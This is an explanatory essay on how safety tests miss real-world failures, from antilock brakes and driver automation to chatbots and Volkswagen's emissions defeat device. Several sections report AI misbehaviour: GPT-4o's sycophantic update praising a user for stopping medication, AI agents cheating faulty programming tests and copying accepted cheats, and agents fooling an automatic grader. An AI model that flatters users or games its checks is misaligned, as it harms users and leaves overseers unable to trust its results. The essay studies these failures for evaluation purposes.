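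Forkenbrock, Flick and Garrott (1999) tested nine vehicles for faulty antilock brake hardware in *A Comprehensive Light Vehicle Antilock Brake System Test Track Performance Evaluation*. The vehicles had systems from eight manufacturers and were driven through 18 stopping situations, including curves, sudden swerves, artificial potholes and lanes that were slippery on one side. One professional driver with 17 years' experience drove every run. ABS shortened nearly all the stops, by about 10 to 13% on dry concrete and 11 to 17% on wet asphalt. Loose gravel was again the exception, with stops 27.2% longer on average. Stops on grass were also about 7% longer for lightly loaded vehicles.

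Early results from the crash reports showed that most run-off-road crashes happened on dry, paved roads, where ABS had done better than ordinary brakes. Forkenbrock and colleagues concluded that poor hardware was unlikely to be the cause. Longer stops on gravel and grass could still make a crash worse after a car leaves the road, and the team had tested those surfaces only at 25 to 35 mph, which leaves some doubt about faster crashes.

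Evidence that drivers misunderstood ABS was easier to find. In a national telephone survey in 1998, many drivers did not know what ABS did, and 18% did not know whether their own car had it. Of those who drove a car with ABS, 65% had received no instruction on it. When ABS operates, the brake pedal vibrates and the system makes a noise, which some drivers mistake for a fault. A driver who then lifts a foot off the pedal, or pumps it as drivers used to do with ordinary brakes, loses much of the benefit. Because a survey can only record what people think they would do, NHTSA also needed to observe drivers in an emergency.

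In *Driver Crash Avoidance Behavior with ABS in an Intersection Incursion Scenario*, Mazzae, Barickman and colleagues (1999) surprised volunteers by deceiving them about the study. They said they were studying normal driving and asked each volunteer to follow another car around a test track, using a new device that displayed the distance between the two cars. The route passed through a junction with a real car waiting on each side. On a later lap, while the volunteer was out of sight, staff replaced the waiting cars with foam copies. On the fourth lap, a cable pulled one of the copies six feet into the volunteer's lane, leaving about two and a half or three seconds to react.

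The researchers were testing a theory about panic steering, in which a frightened driver brakes hard and wrenches the steering wheel at the same time. With ordinary brakes, the front wheels lock and the car goes straight on, perhaps into the obstacle. A car with ABS still obeys the steering, so it misses the obstacle but may leave the road. The volunteers steered as well as braked in 94% of cases on dry pavement and 98% on wet, but only two of the 245 people tested drove completely off the road, both in cars with ABS. Two are far too few to show whether ABS raises the risk by a quarter. The experiment is therefore evidence against panic steering as a common response, but it doesn't rule it out as a cause of some fatal crashes.

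On wet pavement, ABS helped these ordinary drivers a great deal. All 17 people without it hit the foam car, compared with 58% of the 36 who had it. On dry pavement, 45% of those without ABS and 38% of those with it hit the car, a difference that could easily be chance. Pedal force may explain part of the contrast, because ABS corrects excessive braking and can't do much for someone who brakes too gently. In the hardware tests, the professional driver pressed the pedal with more than 150 pounds of force in a panic stop. The surprised volunteers averaged a peak of 64 pounds on dry pavement, and only 31% of them pressed hard enough to activate ABS or lock the wheels.

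In a cursory look at the recordings, the researchers saw nobody pump the brake pedal or pull a foot away in surprise. This weakens the idea that ignorance caused the extra crashes, although the volunteers faced only one kind of emergency, at no more than 45 mph, on a wide, flat area of asphalt.

### Did ABS make drivers take more risks?

The remaining explanation was behavioural adaptation, in which people change their behaviour in response to a safety measure. A driver who expects the brakes to work better may drive faster or closer to the car in front, and so lose some of the added protection.

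*NHTSA Light Vehicle Antilock Brake System Research Program Task 7.1* (Mazzae, Garrott and colleagues, 2001) describes a closed-course experiment on whether drivers speed up when they have ABS. Smiley and Rochford explained the benefits of ABS to 40 drivers and gave half of them 30 minutes of practice at emergency braking. Another 40 drove with ordinary brakes. The drivers who had practised with ABS drove faster, but those who had only heard about it did not drive significantly faster than people with ordinary brakes. Few people who buy a new car get such practice, so the result did not show that the typical owner would speed up.

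NHTSA then looked for the effect on public roads. Mazzae and colleagues placed cameras and laser speed guns on bridges over four Ohio highways and measured cars' speeds after they had passed underneath, so that drivers would not see the equipment and slow down. They used number plates to identify the cars with ABS. Cars with ABS had slightly higher average speeds at each site, but the difference was not statistically significant. Different people also choose different cars, so this comparison cannot fully separate the effect of ABS from differences between drivers.

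*NHTSA Light Vehicle Antilock Brake System Research Program Task 7.2* (Mazzae, Garrott and colleagues, 2002) reports a small naturalistic driving study that avoided that problem by comparing each driver with themselves. Twelve people with long commutes each drove an instrumented Chrysler for a month with ABS and a month without it, and half had ABS first. To turn it off, the staff removed a fuse and hid every sign that the car had the system. They mentioned the type of brakes when listing the car's features, but told the drivers that the study was about normal driving and recording equipment. Halfway through, they told the drivers that they had to change cars because of a sensor fault, which was invented.

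The drivers did not go faster with ABS. Over whole commutes, counting only time spent at 55 mph or more, they averaged 65.1 mph with ABS and 65.3 mph without it. They also did not corner, accelerate or change lanes differently. The same data clearly showed that younger drivers averaged about 3 mph more than older ones, so the method could detect a difference of that size. But a study of 12 drivers on familiar highways cannot rule out a small change, or one confined to rain and snow. The sensors that measured distance to the car ahead failed in half of the vehicles, and the brake-pedal sensors were too unreliable to use.

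The study also suggested that drivers might not adapt to ABS because they had few chances to learn that the brakes were better. In 12 months of driving with ABS, the system activated only 17 times, mostly when someone braked over a bump or a rough patch of road, and only one activation resembled an emergency.

Evans thought some adaptation was almost inevitable. Many people he asked said they sometimes drove faster because of ABS, and none said with confidence that they ever drove more slowly. But he had asked acquaintances and audiences at his talks, who were not a random sample. A study of 213 Norwegian taxis provided better evidence, finding that drivers with ABS followed the car in front more closely. In Munich, researchers randomly assigned drivers to taxis with or without ABS and found no overall difference in crash rates, although the two groups had different kinds of crash. Taxi drivers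 brake far more often than commuters and have more chance to learn what their brakes can do, so the Norwegian and Ohio results may both be right.

Evans also points out that a 1% increase in speed, about two-thirds of a mile per hour in the Ohio commuting study, would matter for safety but be extremely hard to detect in traffic. NHTSA's evidence is strong enough to reject the large increase that the closed-course experiment might have led people to expect, but too limited to show that ABS had no effect on drivers' behavior.

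### The long-term record

From 1995, NHTSA, carmakers and insurers ran a publicity campaign with the slogan "Stomp, stay, and steer" to teach drivers to keep their foot on the brake. Studies published between 2000 and 2002 found that the increase in run-off-road crashes had shrunk and was no longer statistically significant. Many safety experts concluded that drivers had learned to use ABS and the problem had gone away.

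Kahane and Dang point out two faults in that reasoning. The later studies used only two or three years of crash data, so a real increase might not have been statistically significant. They also did not account for airbags, which many models gained at about the same time as ABS. Airbags made some otherwise fatal frontal crashes survivable, and an analysis that left them out would wrongly attribute the lives saved to ABS.

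With 13 years of data, from 1995 to 2007, Kahane and Dang could estimate the effects more precisely. Light trucks here include pickups, SUVs and vans:

| Type of crash | Fatal crashes: cars | Fatal crashes: light trucks | All crashes: cars | All crashes: light trucks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All types | 1% fewer | 1% more | 6% fewer | 8% fewer |
| Running off the road | 9% more | 6% more | 1% more | 11% fewer |
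| Hitting another vehicle, driver at fault | 4% fewer | 1% more | 17% fewer | 20% fewer |

ABS had no detectable overall effect on fatal crashes. The reductions of 6 and 8% in crashes of all severities were statistically significant, and since most crashes are not fatal, ABS prevented many injuries and a lot of damage. As expected from the track tests, the benefit was largest on wet, snowy or icy roads, where drivers of cars with ABS caused 37% fewer collisions with other vehicles.

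But ABS was still associated with a statistically significant 9% increase in fatal run-off-road crashes among cars, and a 34% increase on wet, snowy or icy roads. Newer cars showed about the same increase as older ones, so flaws in early ABS designs are an unlikely cause. The drop from 28% to 9% after the mid-1990s fits the idea that drivers had learned to use the system, but does not prove it. Kahane and Dang write that NHTSA was "still unable to provide a convincing explanation" for the crashes that remained.

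Drinking drivers, whom researchers could hardly recruit for a braking test, may help explain the early increase in fatal crashes with ABS. Harless and Hoffer (2002), as summarised by Kahane and Dang, found that the increase occurred almost entirely among these drivers. From 1993 to 1995, drinking drivers with ABS had 64% more fatal crashes than expected, while sober drivers with ABS had 11% fewer. The excess had disappeared by 1996 to 1998, which again might mean that people had learned. NHTSA's instrumented-car study sensibly excluded anyone with a drink-driving conviction, but this also left out the people most likely to account for the excess crashes.

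Track tests had therefore misled people about ABS twice. The measured stopping distances were right, but they led people to expect the system to prevent more deaths than it did. An experiment with drivers on a closed course then suggested that ABS would make people speed, but researchers could not find that change on ordinary roads.

Electronic stability control eventually made the problem less important because it depends much less on what the driver does in a panic. It detects when a car starts to slide away from the course the driver is steering and brakes individual wheels to bring it back, even if the driver has not touched the pedal. NHTSA estimated that the two systems together cut fatal run-off-road crashes by 30% in cars and 68% in light trucks.

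### Partial automation

ABS acts so rarely that most drivers have little to adapt to, whereas partial automation works for minutes or hours at a time. It keeps the car in its lane and at a set distance from the vehicle ahead, while the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over. The 100-Car study had already found that inattention often precedes a crash, and partial automation gives the driver less to do.

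In *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial* (2021), Reagan, Teoh and colleagues at IIHS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology followed 20 drivers for a month. Ten of them had a Volvo with a system that steered and controlled speed. By the end of the month, these drivers were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement, such as using a phone or taking both hands off the wheel, as they had been at the start. They were also about 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel with the system on as when driving manually. Testing these drivers only on their first day would have missed the increase in disengagement, because they were still being careful with an unfamiliar system.

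Drivers also learn how to satisfy the safeguards. In 2024, IIHS reported on 14 people who drove a Tesla with Autopilot for a month. They covered more than 12,000 miles with it on and received 3,858 warnings to pay attention. They usually responded within about three seconds, often just by nudging the steering wheel. As they learned the timing of the warnings over the weeks, they did more things unrelated to driving. They would have done very well on a test of whether drivers respond to warnings, even though responding quickly was partly what allowed them to remain inattentive.

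Both studies were small, and neither could measure crashes. To study crashes, IIHS and its sister organisation, the Highway Loss Data Institute, examined insurance claims and police reports for Nissan and BMW models. They found that crash-avoidance features such as AEB were associated with fewer crashes, but found no convincing evidence that adding partial automation prevented additional crashes. Such records generally show whether a car has a system but not whether it was on at the time, so a benefit or harm that occurs only during use could be hard to detect. The evidence does not show that partial automation has made driving more dangerous overall, but it gives carmakers little basis for selling it as a safety feature.

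### Chatbots and the people who use them

People who test a chatbot also behave differently from its users. A tester usually works through a list of tasks and then stops. A user may be upset, want approval for a decision already made, or return to the same conversation for weeks.

OpenAI learned how much this mattered in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version was much more sycophantic, pleasing users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. The company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what happened before and after the release.

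Before the release, OpenAI ran automated tests of abilities such as mathematics and coding, along with separate safety evaluations. Experienced staff also talked with the model, and OpenAI compared it with the old version in a trial with a small share of users. The automated results looked good, and the users in the trial seemed to like the new version, but some of the experienced staff said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. None of the tests used to approve the release measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable results than to the staff's unease, which it later called the wrong decision.

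OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI said that besides flattering people, the model had validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. The BBC reported that, according to one user, ChatGPT said it was proud of them when they told it they had stopped taking their medication.

Training had probably made the model more sycophantic. Developers train chatbots partly with reward signals, which are scores that make highly rated kinds of answer more likely. For this update, OpenAI had added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It thinks the combined changes weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy, since people sometimes prefer the more agreeable answer.

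The trial with real users also missed the problem, because it recorded whether people liked the model. Approval is a proxy for being well served, as stopping distance is for safety, but someone who gets support for a bad decision may be delighted at the time. OpenAI also said that many more people had begun to ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice than a year earlier, and that its safety work had not focused enough on this.

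OpenAI promised to add sycophancy to its release tests and to let behavioural problems block a launch even when the numbers looked good. It also said it would give more weight to testers' impressions and invite some users to try new versions before release. These changes are reasonable, but a new sycophancy test mainly protects against the failure the company had just seen. The testers' vague discomfort was useful because nobody had to know in advance what to measure.

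A test with one question and one answer would also miss failures that appear only in long conversations. In *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges, and that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. For example, when someone first mentions suicidal intent, ChatGPT might correctly direct them to a suicide hotline, but after many more messages it might give a reply that breaks its rules.

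Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) measured a milder version of this in *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*. They took tasks that normally come with complete instructions, such as writing code, and split the instructions into pieces. A simulated user then revealed one piece at a time, as people often do when they have not fully worked out what they want. Average performance fell by 39% across 15 models and six kinds of task. The models did almost as well as with the original instructions when they received all the pieces in a single message, so the splitting itself caused little of the loss. They tended to guess at a full answer too early and then stick to it.

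Those models date from early 2025 or before, and current ones may cope better. The users were simulated, and a real person might notice the mistake and start again. Still, the experiment shows that a developer who knows how people use a chatbot can include that behaviour in a controlled test and find failures that a standard benchmark, with its fixed set of questions, does not reveal.

Tests can also include users' emotions. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable and more sycophantic* (2025), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher of the University of Oxford trained five models to reply more warmly and compared each with its original on factual questions, medical questions and questions that invited false or conspiratorial answers. The warm versions' error rate was about 7 percentage points higher on average, and the gap grew to about 12 points when the user's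 message expressed sadness. The warm versions were also more likely to agree with false beliefs that users stated.

On standard benchmarks of knowledge and mathematics, however, the warm models mostly scored about as well as the originals. A developer who relied on those scores would have concluded that only the models' tone had changed. Many of the extra errors appeared when the person asking was sad or already believed the wrong answer, and benchmark questions include nothing about the person asking. The researchers also trained some models to be colder in the same way, and these did not become less reliable, which suggests that the warmth caused the errors and not the extra training. The researchers used their own training method, so the size of the effect may differ in commercial chatbots.

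## Failures too rare for a test to show

OpenAI's update gave sycophantic responses so often that the company began withdrawing it within days. Many of the worst failures are much rarer. A test can include the right situation and realistic users and still miss them because it ends before they happen.

### How much a clean run proves

Suppose that a product fails with probability p in each trial, such as a mile driven or a conversation held. It gets through one trial with probability 1 − p, and through n trials in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For small p, this is very close to exp(−np), where exp is the exponential function. Setting that chance to 5% gives the number of trials needed:

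exp(−np) = 0.05, so np ≈ 3 and n ≈ 3/p

It takes about 3/p trials without a failure to rule out a failure rate above p with 95% confidence, because a product that failed at a rate of p or more would get through that many trials without a failure at most 5% of the time. For example, 3,000 trials without a failure rule out a rate above 1 in 1,000, but the product could still fail once in every 5,000 trials.

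In 2013, Americans died in traffic at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. In *Driving to Safety*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated that self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they do no worse. A fleet of 100 cars running day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's fleet, which later became Waymo, drove about 1.3 million miles between 2009 and 2015.

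The US death rate has hardly changed since then. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026) puts it at 1.10 per 100 million miles, which would require 272 million miles. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* estimates a rate of 1.02 for the first half of 2026, which would require 294 million miles. Rates are usually lower in the first half of the year, so the full-year figure is the fairer benchmark. The rate varies more by state than by season. In 2025, Massachusetts had 0.57 deaths per 100 million miles and New Mexico had 1.59, so the same demonstration would take about 526 million miles to match the rate in Massachusetts and 188 million to match the rate in New Mexico.

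These distances are minimums because they assume that nobody dies. After one death, the required distance rises from 3/p to about 4.7/p, or 431 million miles at the 2025 rate. Measuring the death rate to within 20%, instead of only showing that it is below a limit, takes about 96 deaths. Kalra and Paddock calculate that this would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same 100 cars. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a few million miles without an injury would be enough to show that the injury rate is below a limit.

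Waymo has since driven more than 100 million miles with nobody at the wheel, but largely in its regular service on public streets, so the risk of deaths is now being tested in the field.

The same calculation applies to AI models. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues consider a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. Their method replays recorded conversations with an unreleased model, and they note that replaying 1 million would probably not reveal such a failure. The chance of seeing it at least once is 1 − exp(−0.1), or just under 10%. Ruling out a failure rate this high with 95% confidence would take about 30 million conversations without a failure. If 700 million people each held one conversation a week, the failure would happen about 70 times a week.

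### What the bound assumes

The formula assumes that trials are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't change the odds for the next. Road deaths aren't quite independent, because one crash can kill several people. The blog Driverless Future argues that analysts should count fatal crashes instead of deaths, which raises the requirement to 291 million miles. The problem can be much larger for AI. A developer who generates a million prompts from one template has not run a million independent trials, since a model that handles the first few will probably handle the rest.

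The trials must also resemble ordinary use, and testers must recognise every failure they see, which is hard when graders misjudge rare behaviours.

Finally, the product must stay the same. An update can raise or lower the failure rate, so miles driven before it are only indirect evidence about the new version. A company that changes its software every few weeks may never collect 272 million miles on any one version. It can argue that a small update leaves most of the old evidence valid, but that argument rests on engineering judgement rather than on the formula.

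### Brakes that stop for nothing

A safety system can also fail by acting when it should not. If automatic emergency braking (AEB) stops a car hard on an empty road, the driver behind may run into it. AEB has many more chances to brake falsely than to miss an emergency, because a false alarm can happen at any moment of driving and emergencies are rare. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a car meets a real emergency once in 100,000 miles and brakes for nothing once in 50,000. Both events are rare, yet even if AEB responds to every emergency, two out of three of its hard stops will be false alarms.

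NHTSA's 2024 rule requiring AEB on new cars and light trucks includes two tests for false braking. In one, the car drives over a steel plate like those that road crews lay over trenches. In the other, it passes between two parked cars. AEB must not add more than 0.25 g of braking in either test. A radar that always mistakes a steel plate for a vehicle would fail, so the tests exclude some bad designs, but they are poor at detecting occasional errors. A tester who drives over the plate seven times without a false stop has ruled out only an error rate above about 35% per run. (This figure comes from the exact formula because 3/p is a poor approximation for so few runs.) These runs also don't test how AEB responds to bridges, road signs or shadows.

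Instrumented trucks provide much more exposure. Virginia Tech's *Field Study of Heavy-Vehicle Crash Avoidance Systems* (2016), conducted for NHTSA, followed 150 trucks over about 3 million miles. Reviewers watched video of roughly 6,000 activations, mostly warnings but also some automatic braking. They found both justified and false activations, and could see from the video what had triggered the false ones. If the trucks had made no false stops over 3 million miles, the study would have ruled out a rate above one per million miles.

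Complaints cover far more miles but contain much less information. In February 2022, NHTSA opened an investigation into about 1.7 million Honda CR-Vs and Accords after 278 owners complained that their cars had braked for no apparent reason. If each car covered 10,000 miles a year, these models drove 17 billion miles annually, more than 5,000 times the distance in the truck study. But the 278 complaints can't be turned into a rate, because most drivers who experience a brief false stop probably never report it, and some who do may have missed a hazard that the car detected. The three sources work best together. Complaints can reveal that a problem exists, instrumented vehicles can show how often it happens and why, and a track test can then reproduce the cause.

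### Counting near-crashes

Researchers can compensate for the scarcity of crashes by also counting near-crashes, as the 100-Car team did. Guo and colleagues tested whether near-crashes were a good substitute for crashes.

Much of their evidence is encouraging. Drivers with more near-crashes also had more crashes, and the expected number of crashes was 1.23 times as high for each additional near-crash. A driver with ten more near-crashes than another would therefore be expected to have about eight times as many crashes. Crashes and near-crashes had about the same number of contributing factors on average, such as drowsiness or an icy road, and no factor appeared only in crashes.

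But drivers braked, swerved or otherwise responded in 95% of near-crashes and only 66% of crashes. In conflicts with a vehicle ahead, they reacted in all 377 near-crashes but in just 5 of 14 crashes. Part of this difference arises because a near-crash, by definition, requires an evasive manoeuvre. Guo and colleagues say the difference does not matter for studying risk, because a driver's reaction is an outcome and not a cause. That is reasonable for something like an icy road, but less convincing for inattention, which causes crashes largely by preventing or delaying the reaction.

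Guo and colleagues also examined whether the ratio of crashes to near-crashes stays constant. If every kind of driving produced ten near-crashes per crash, combining them would multiply every crash count by eleven and leave the odds ratios unchanged. The ratio did not differ significantly with driver age, lighting or weather, although 69 crashes were too few to be likely to show a moderate difference. It did change with traffic density, road curvature and surface condition.

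Adding near-crashes to the crash data made the estimated risks more precise but too low for every factor the team assessed. A behaviour that stops drivers from reacting turns some near-crashes into crashes, so it is less common among the near-crashes that remain. Because the estimates were always too low, a factor that looks dangerous in the combined data is probably at least as dangerous as it looks.

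Near-crashes are much less useful for predicting how many crashes will happen. The 100-Car study recorded about 11 near-crashes for each crash with complete data, while SHRP 2 identified fewer than two per crash. Applying the first ratio to the near-crashes in SHRP 2 would have given about a sixth of the true number of crashes.

### Extrapolating from the most extreme cases

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that describes the largest or smallest values in a sample, is another way to deal with the scarcity. Engineers use it to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of river levels. They fit a curve to the highest levels on record and extend it to levels nobody has measured yet.

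On the road, the measurement might be the time between one car leaving a spot and another arriving there. Most pairs of cars miss each other by several seconds and a few by a fraction of a second, and a gap of zero is a collision. Researchers can film a junction, fit a curve to the shortest gaps and use it to estimate how often the gap should reach zero. Songchitruksa and Tarko (2006), in *The Extreme Value Theory Approach to Safety Estimation*, did this for right-angle collisions at junctions with traffic lights. They found a promising relationship between their estimates and the junctions' crash records, but the estimates were imprecise.

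Unlike a simple count of near-crashes, this method uses how close each event came to a crash, and it does not need a fixed ratio between near-crashes and crashes. But it assumes that crashes are the extreme end of the same range of events, which the 100-Car recordings give some reason to doubt. If most drivers who narrowly miss the car ahead brake in time, and most who hit it never react, some crashes may come from a different process that near-crashes do not reveal. A curve fitted to attentive drivers' closest calls could then badly underestimate how often inattentive drivers crash.

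AI developers can apply extreme value theory to a more directly measurable quantity, the probability that a given query produces the unwanted behaviour. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call this the query's elicitation probability. A chatbot's answers vary between attempts, so a question that gets a safe answer on the first try may get a harmful one on the thousandth. A query with an elicitation probability of 1% usually passes a single test, just as a near-crash causes no damage, but it shows that the model is closer to failing than a query with a probability of one in a billion does.

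The researchers measured these probabilities for a small set of queries and looked at how the highest ones grew as the set got larger. Extreme value theory led them to expect a regular pattern: each tenfold increase in the number of queries should shrink the negative logarithm of the highest probability by the same factor. The following invented example uses logarithms to base 10:

| Number of queries | Negative logarithm of the highest probability | Highest probability |
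|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 3 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 (measured) | 2 | 1% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 1.33 | 4.6% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 0.89 | 13% |

The logarithm falls to two-thirds of its value between the measured rows, so the forecast multiplies it by two-thirds again at each step. The actual method transforms the ten highest values to make the pattern linear, then fits a straight line to them.

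Jones and colleagues tested the forecasting method on requests for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with up to 100,000 generated queries for each. In most of the experiments, they measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence or keyword, which takes much less computation than generating thousands of full answers. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000.

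A factor of ten is a wide margin, and some forecasts missed by far more. The average error across all settings was a factor of about 50. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the queries, not only the worst, had an average error of a factor of about 250. It also underestimated the danger 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the extreme value method. Underestimates are worse than overestimates here because they could lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

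The same study forecast the chance that at least one answer in a whole deployment would be harmful. This chance can be high even if no single query is especially risky. If 100,000 queries each have a 1 in 50,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one is 1 − exp(−2), or 86%. A developer who searches only for the query most likely to produce a harmful answer would miss this risk.

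The method has been tested only at a fairly small scale. The largest deployment in the study was at most 1,000 times the size of the evaluation, whereas a popular chatbot answers billions of queries. Jones and colleagues think the forecasts can extend to that scale, but they could not check. Because the forecast relies on ten data points, it is also sensitive to which queries are in the sample. The evaluation and the simulated deployment drew on the same pool of queries, while real users change what they ask and attackers adapt to what works. In a separate experiment on power-seeking and similar actions, the models answered multiple-choice questions, and their answers may be weak evidence of what an agent with real tools would do.

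*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) also reports reliable forecasts from extreme value theory. Its 7,725 queries were 25 paraphrases each of 309 original queries, and the researchers used 30% of the paraphrases to forecast the other 70%. The forecast therefore covered only a little more than twice as many queries as the evaluation, and many were probably very similar to queries already tested.

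Williams and colleagues suggest a different remedy, stratified sampling. A developer would test more of the conversations in which a failure seems likely, then correct for their overrepresentation when estimating the overall rate. This saves much testing if the developer has guessed correctly where the failures are. It doesn't help with a failure that nobody thought to look for, or one that depends on a new ability not used in old conversations.

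### When a whole fleet fails together

The calculations so far treat each car or conversation as a separate trial. That is roughly right for human drivers, who differ in skill and attention and seldom make the same mistake at the same moment. But robotaxis of the same model run the same software, so a condition that causes an error in one car may cause it in all of them.

On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco affected about 130,000 customers and disabled many traffic lights. Waymo's robotaxis stopped at junctions and blocked traffic, and the company suspended its service. Waymo later explained that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes send remote staff a confirmation request before crossing. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the power cut produced so many requests at once that replies were delayed, and the waiting cars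 added to the congestion.

A test of one car at one dark signal would probably have gone well, because an employee would have been free to answer the car's request. In a hypothetical example, ten employees can each handle 30 requests an hour. At 250 requests an hour, hardly any car waits long. At 600, the queue grows by 300 every hour, and each stationary car may hold up others. The fault was having too few staff for the number of cars, which a test of a single car cannot reveal.

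Waymo has had other such failures since. Dozens of its cars got stuck in traffic after San Francisco's Fourth of July fireworks in 2026, and some ran out of power and needed towing, according to The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic*. Campbell (2026) reports in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* that the company paused its service in the city again in November, after several cars could not get through flooded streets. Neither event was especially violent, and The Machine Record lists no injuries in July. But a stranded fleet can block an ambulance where one broken-down car usually would not.

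Cars that run the same software can all fail at the same time. In a hypothetical fleet of 1,000 cars, each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of stalling on any given day. If the cars stall independently, about one will stall each day, and almost never more than five. If they stall only because of a fault they all share, none will stall on most days, but all 1,000 will stall at once about every 1,000 days. Each car has the same failure rate in both cases, so even a perfect measurement of that rate would not show which pattern to expect.

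What counts as a trial also depends on the failure. A thousand cars driving for a day provide plenty of evidence about ordinary junctions, but none about city-wide power cuts unless one happens that day. To rule out a fleet-wide failure in more than 1 in 100 power cuts, a company would need about 300 power cuts without such a failure, however many cars it had on the road. It can learn more by simulating a power cut with the whole fleet and its support staff, but only if someone thinks to do so.

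### Cheating that spreads among AI agents

Copies of an AI model also share their weaknesses, and agents that work together can influence one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied this influence in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. The agents had to solve programming problems, but one of the automatic tests was faulty, and correct code would fail it. An agent could act honestly by submitting correct code anyway or reporting the faulty test, or it could cheat by writing code designed to pass that test, which its instructions forbade.

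Seven percent of the agents working alone cheated. Vaid then gave agents a shared record of their teammates' work, marked as accepted or rejected. Among agents who saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. The model and the rule against cheating were the same throughout, so an evaluation of single agents would have greatly underestimated how often agents cheat in a team once they have seen a cheat accepted.

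If 16 agents each had an independent 7% chance of cheating, the chance of at least one cheating would be 69%. Most of the others might follow once they saw the cheat marked as accepted. These numbers are only an illustration, because the rate of first cheats varied widely with the instructions. In one experiment, 33% of agents in teams cheated before seeing any teammate's work. Vaid traced this mainly to a single sentence telling them that code passing the visible tests would be accepted.

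Rejecting a cheat did not reliably stop other agents from copying it. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents who saw the cheats in the record then cheated. The rejected code still showed them a way to pass the test. A warning from an honest agent helped more, with 20% of agents cheating when the record did not say whether the cheat had been accepted. When the record marked the cheat as accepted, 82% cheated despite the warning.

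Vaid tested how far cheating could spread by building 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the work of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round. The share of other agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after it began cheating to 30% three rounds later. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. Cheating carried over to new problems in some settings but not in others. On a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, but in a separate experiment, 70% of agents that had seen a cheat accepted went on to cheat again on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that had not.

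The results also depended on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Most of the detailed results come from one OpenAI model, all the tasks involved programming, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. The experiments show that cheating can spread quickly once it starts, but they do not measure how often it starts in ordinary use.

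A case at Google DeepMind shows that agents can start cheating on their own. Import AI (2026), a newsletter, describes a simulation in which 100 agents worked together on 71 mathematical problems. They had correctly solved 37 when one found a way to fool the automatic grader. The trick spread through their shared library, and within 27 minutes the group had used it to get the remaining 34 marked as solved. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* is more cautious about influence among agents in other incidents from 2026, because some of those agents may have found their peers' suggestions only because they were already looking for ways to cheat.

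Vaid recommends that evaluations let agents see one another's graded work. This would expose the problem, but a clean result would then require many more agents, because agents who influence one another do not count as separate trials. Vaid's 12 networks contained more than 3,000 agents but amount to only 12 trials of whether cheating takes hold in a network. If it had taken hold in none of them, that would have ruled out only a rate above about 22%.

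## Products that behave differently when they recognise a test

A test can cover the right situation, run long enough and still mislead if the product detects the test and behaves better while it lasts. Volkswagen sold diesel cars that did this in the United States from model year 2009. Regulators began to find out only after university researchers drove three diesel cars around California with a gas analyser on board.

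### How the cars recognised the laboratory

Diesel engines emit nitrogen oxides (NOx), which help to form ozone pollution. Before a carmaker can sell a car in the United States, it has to show the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) that the car's NOx emissions stay below a limit, which was 0.07 grams per mile for these cars. A laboratory puts the car on a chassis dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets the wheels turn while the car stands still. A driver follows the FTP-75 cycle, a published speed profile that imitates 11 miles of city traffic in about 31 minutes. Contag, Li and colleagues point out in *How They Did It* that a fixed, public cycle lets any independent laboratory repeat the test fairly, but also lets carmakers know exactly what the test will look like.

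Volkswagen admitted in its plea agreement with the US Department of Justice that supervisors working on a new engine around 2006 had realised the engine could not both meet the coming NOx limit and attract enough buyers. Every way of cutting NOx has a drawback. Feeding exhaust gas back into the engine produces more soot, which wears out the filter that catches it. Injecting a urea solution into the exhaust requires a tank, and a bigger tank leaves less room for luggage. Volkswagen's software applied the full emissions controls during a test and weakened them on the road.

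Contag and colleagues worked out from the engine software how the cars recognised a test. When the engine started, a routine labelled the "acoustic condition" checked the air pressure and several temperatures, using ranges so wide that almost any start passed. It then compared the time elapsed with the distance covered. Later versions stored up to seven pairs of curves, most of which matched official test cycles. Each pair gave the shortest and longest distances a car on that cycle could have covered at each moment. Once the distance had fallen outside every stored pair of curves, the routine ruled out a test and the engine changed to its road settings.

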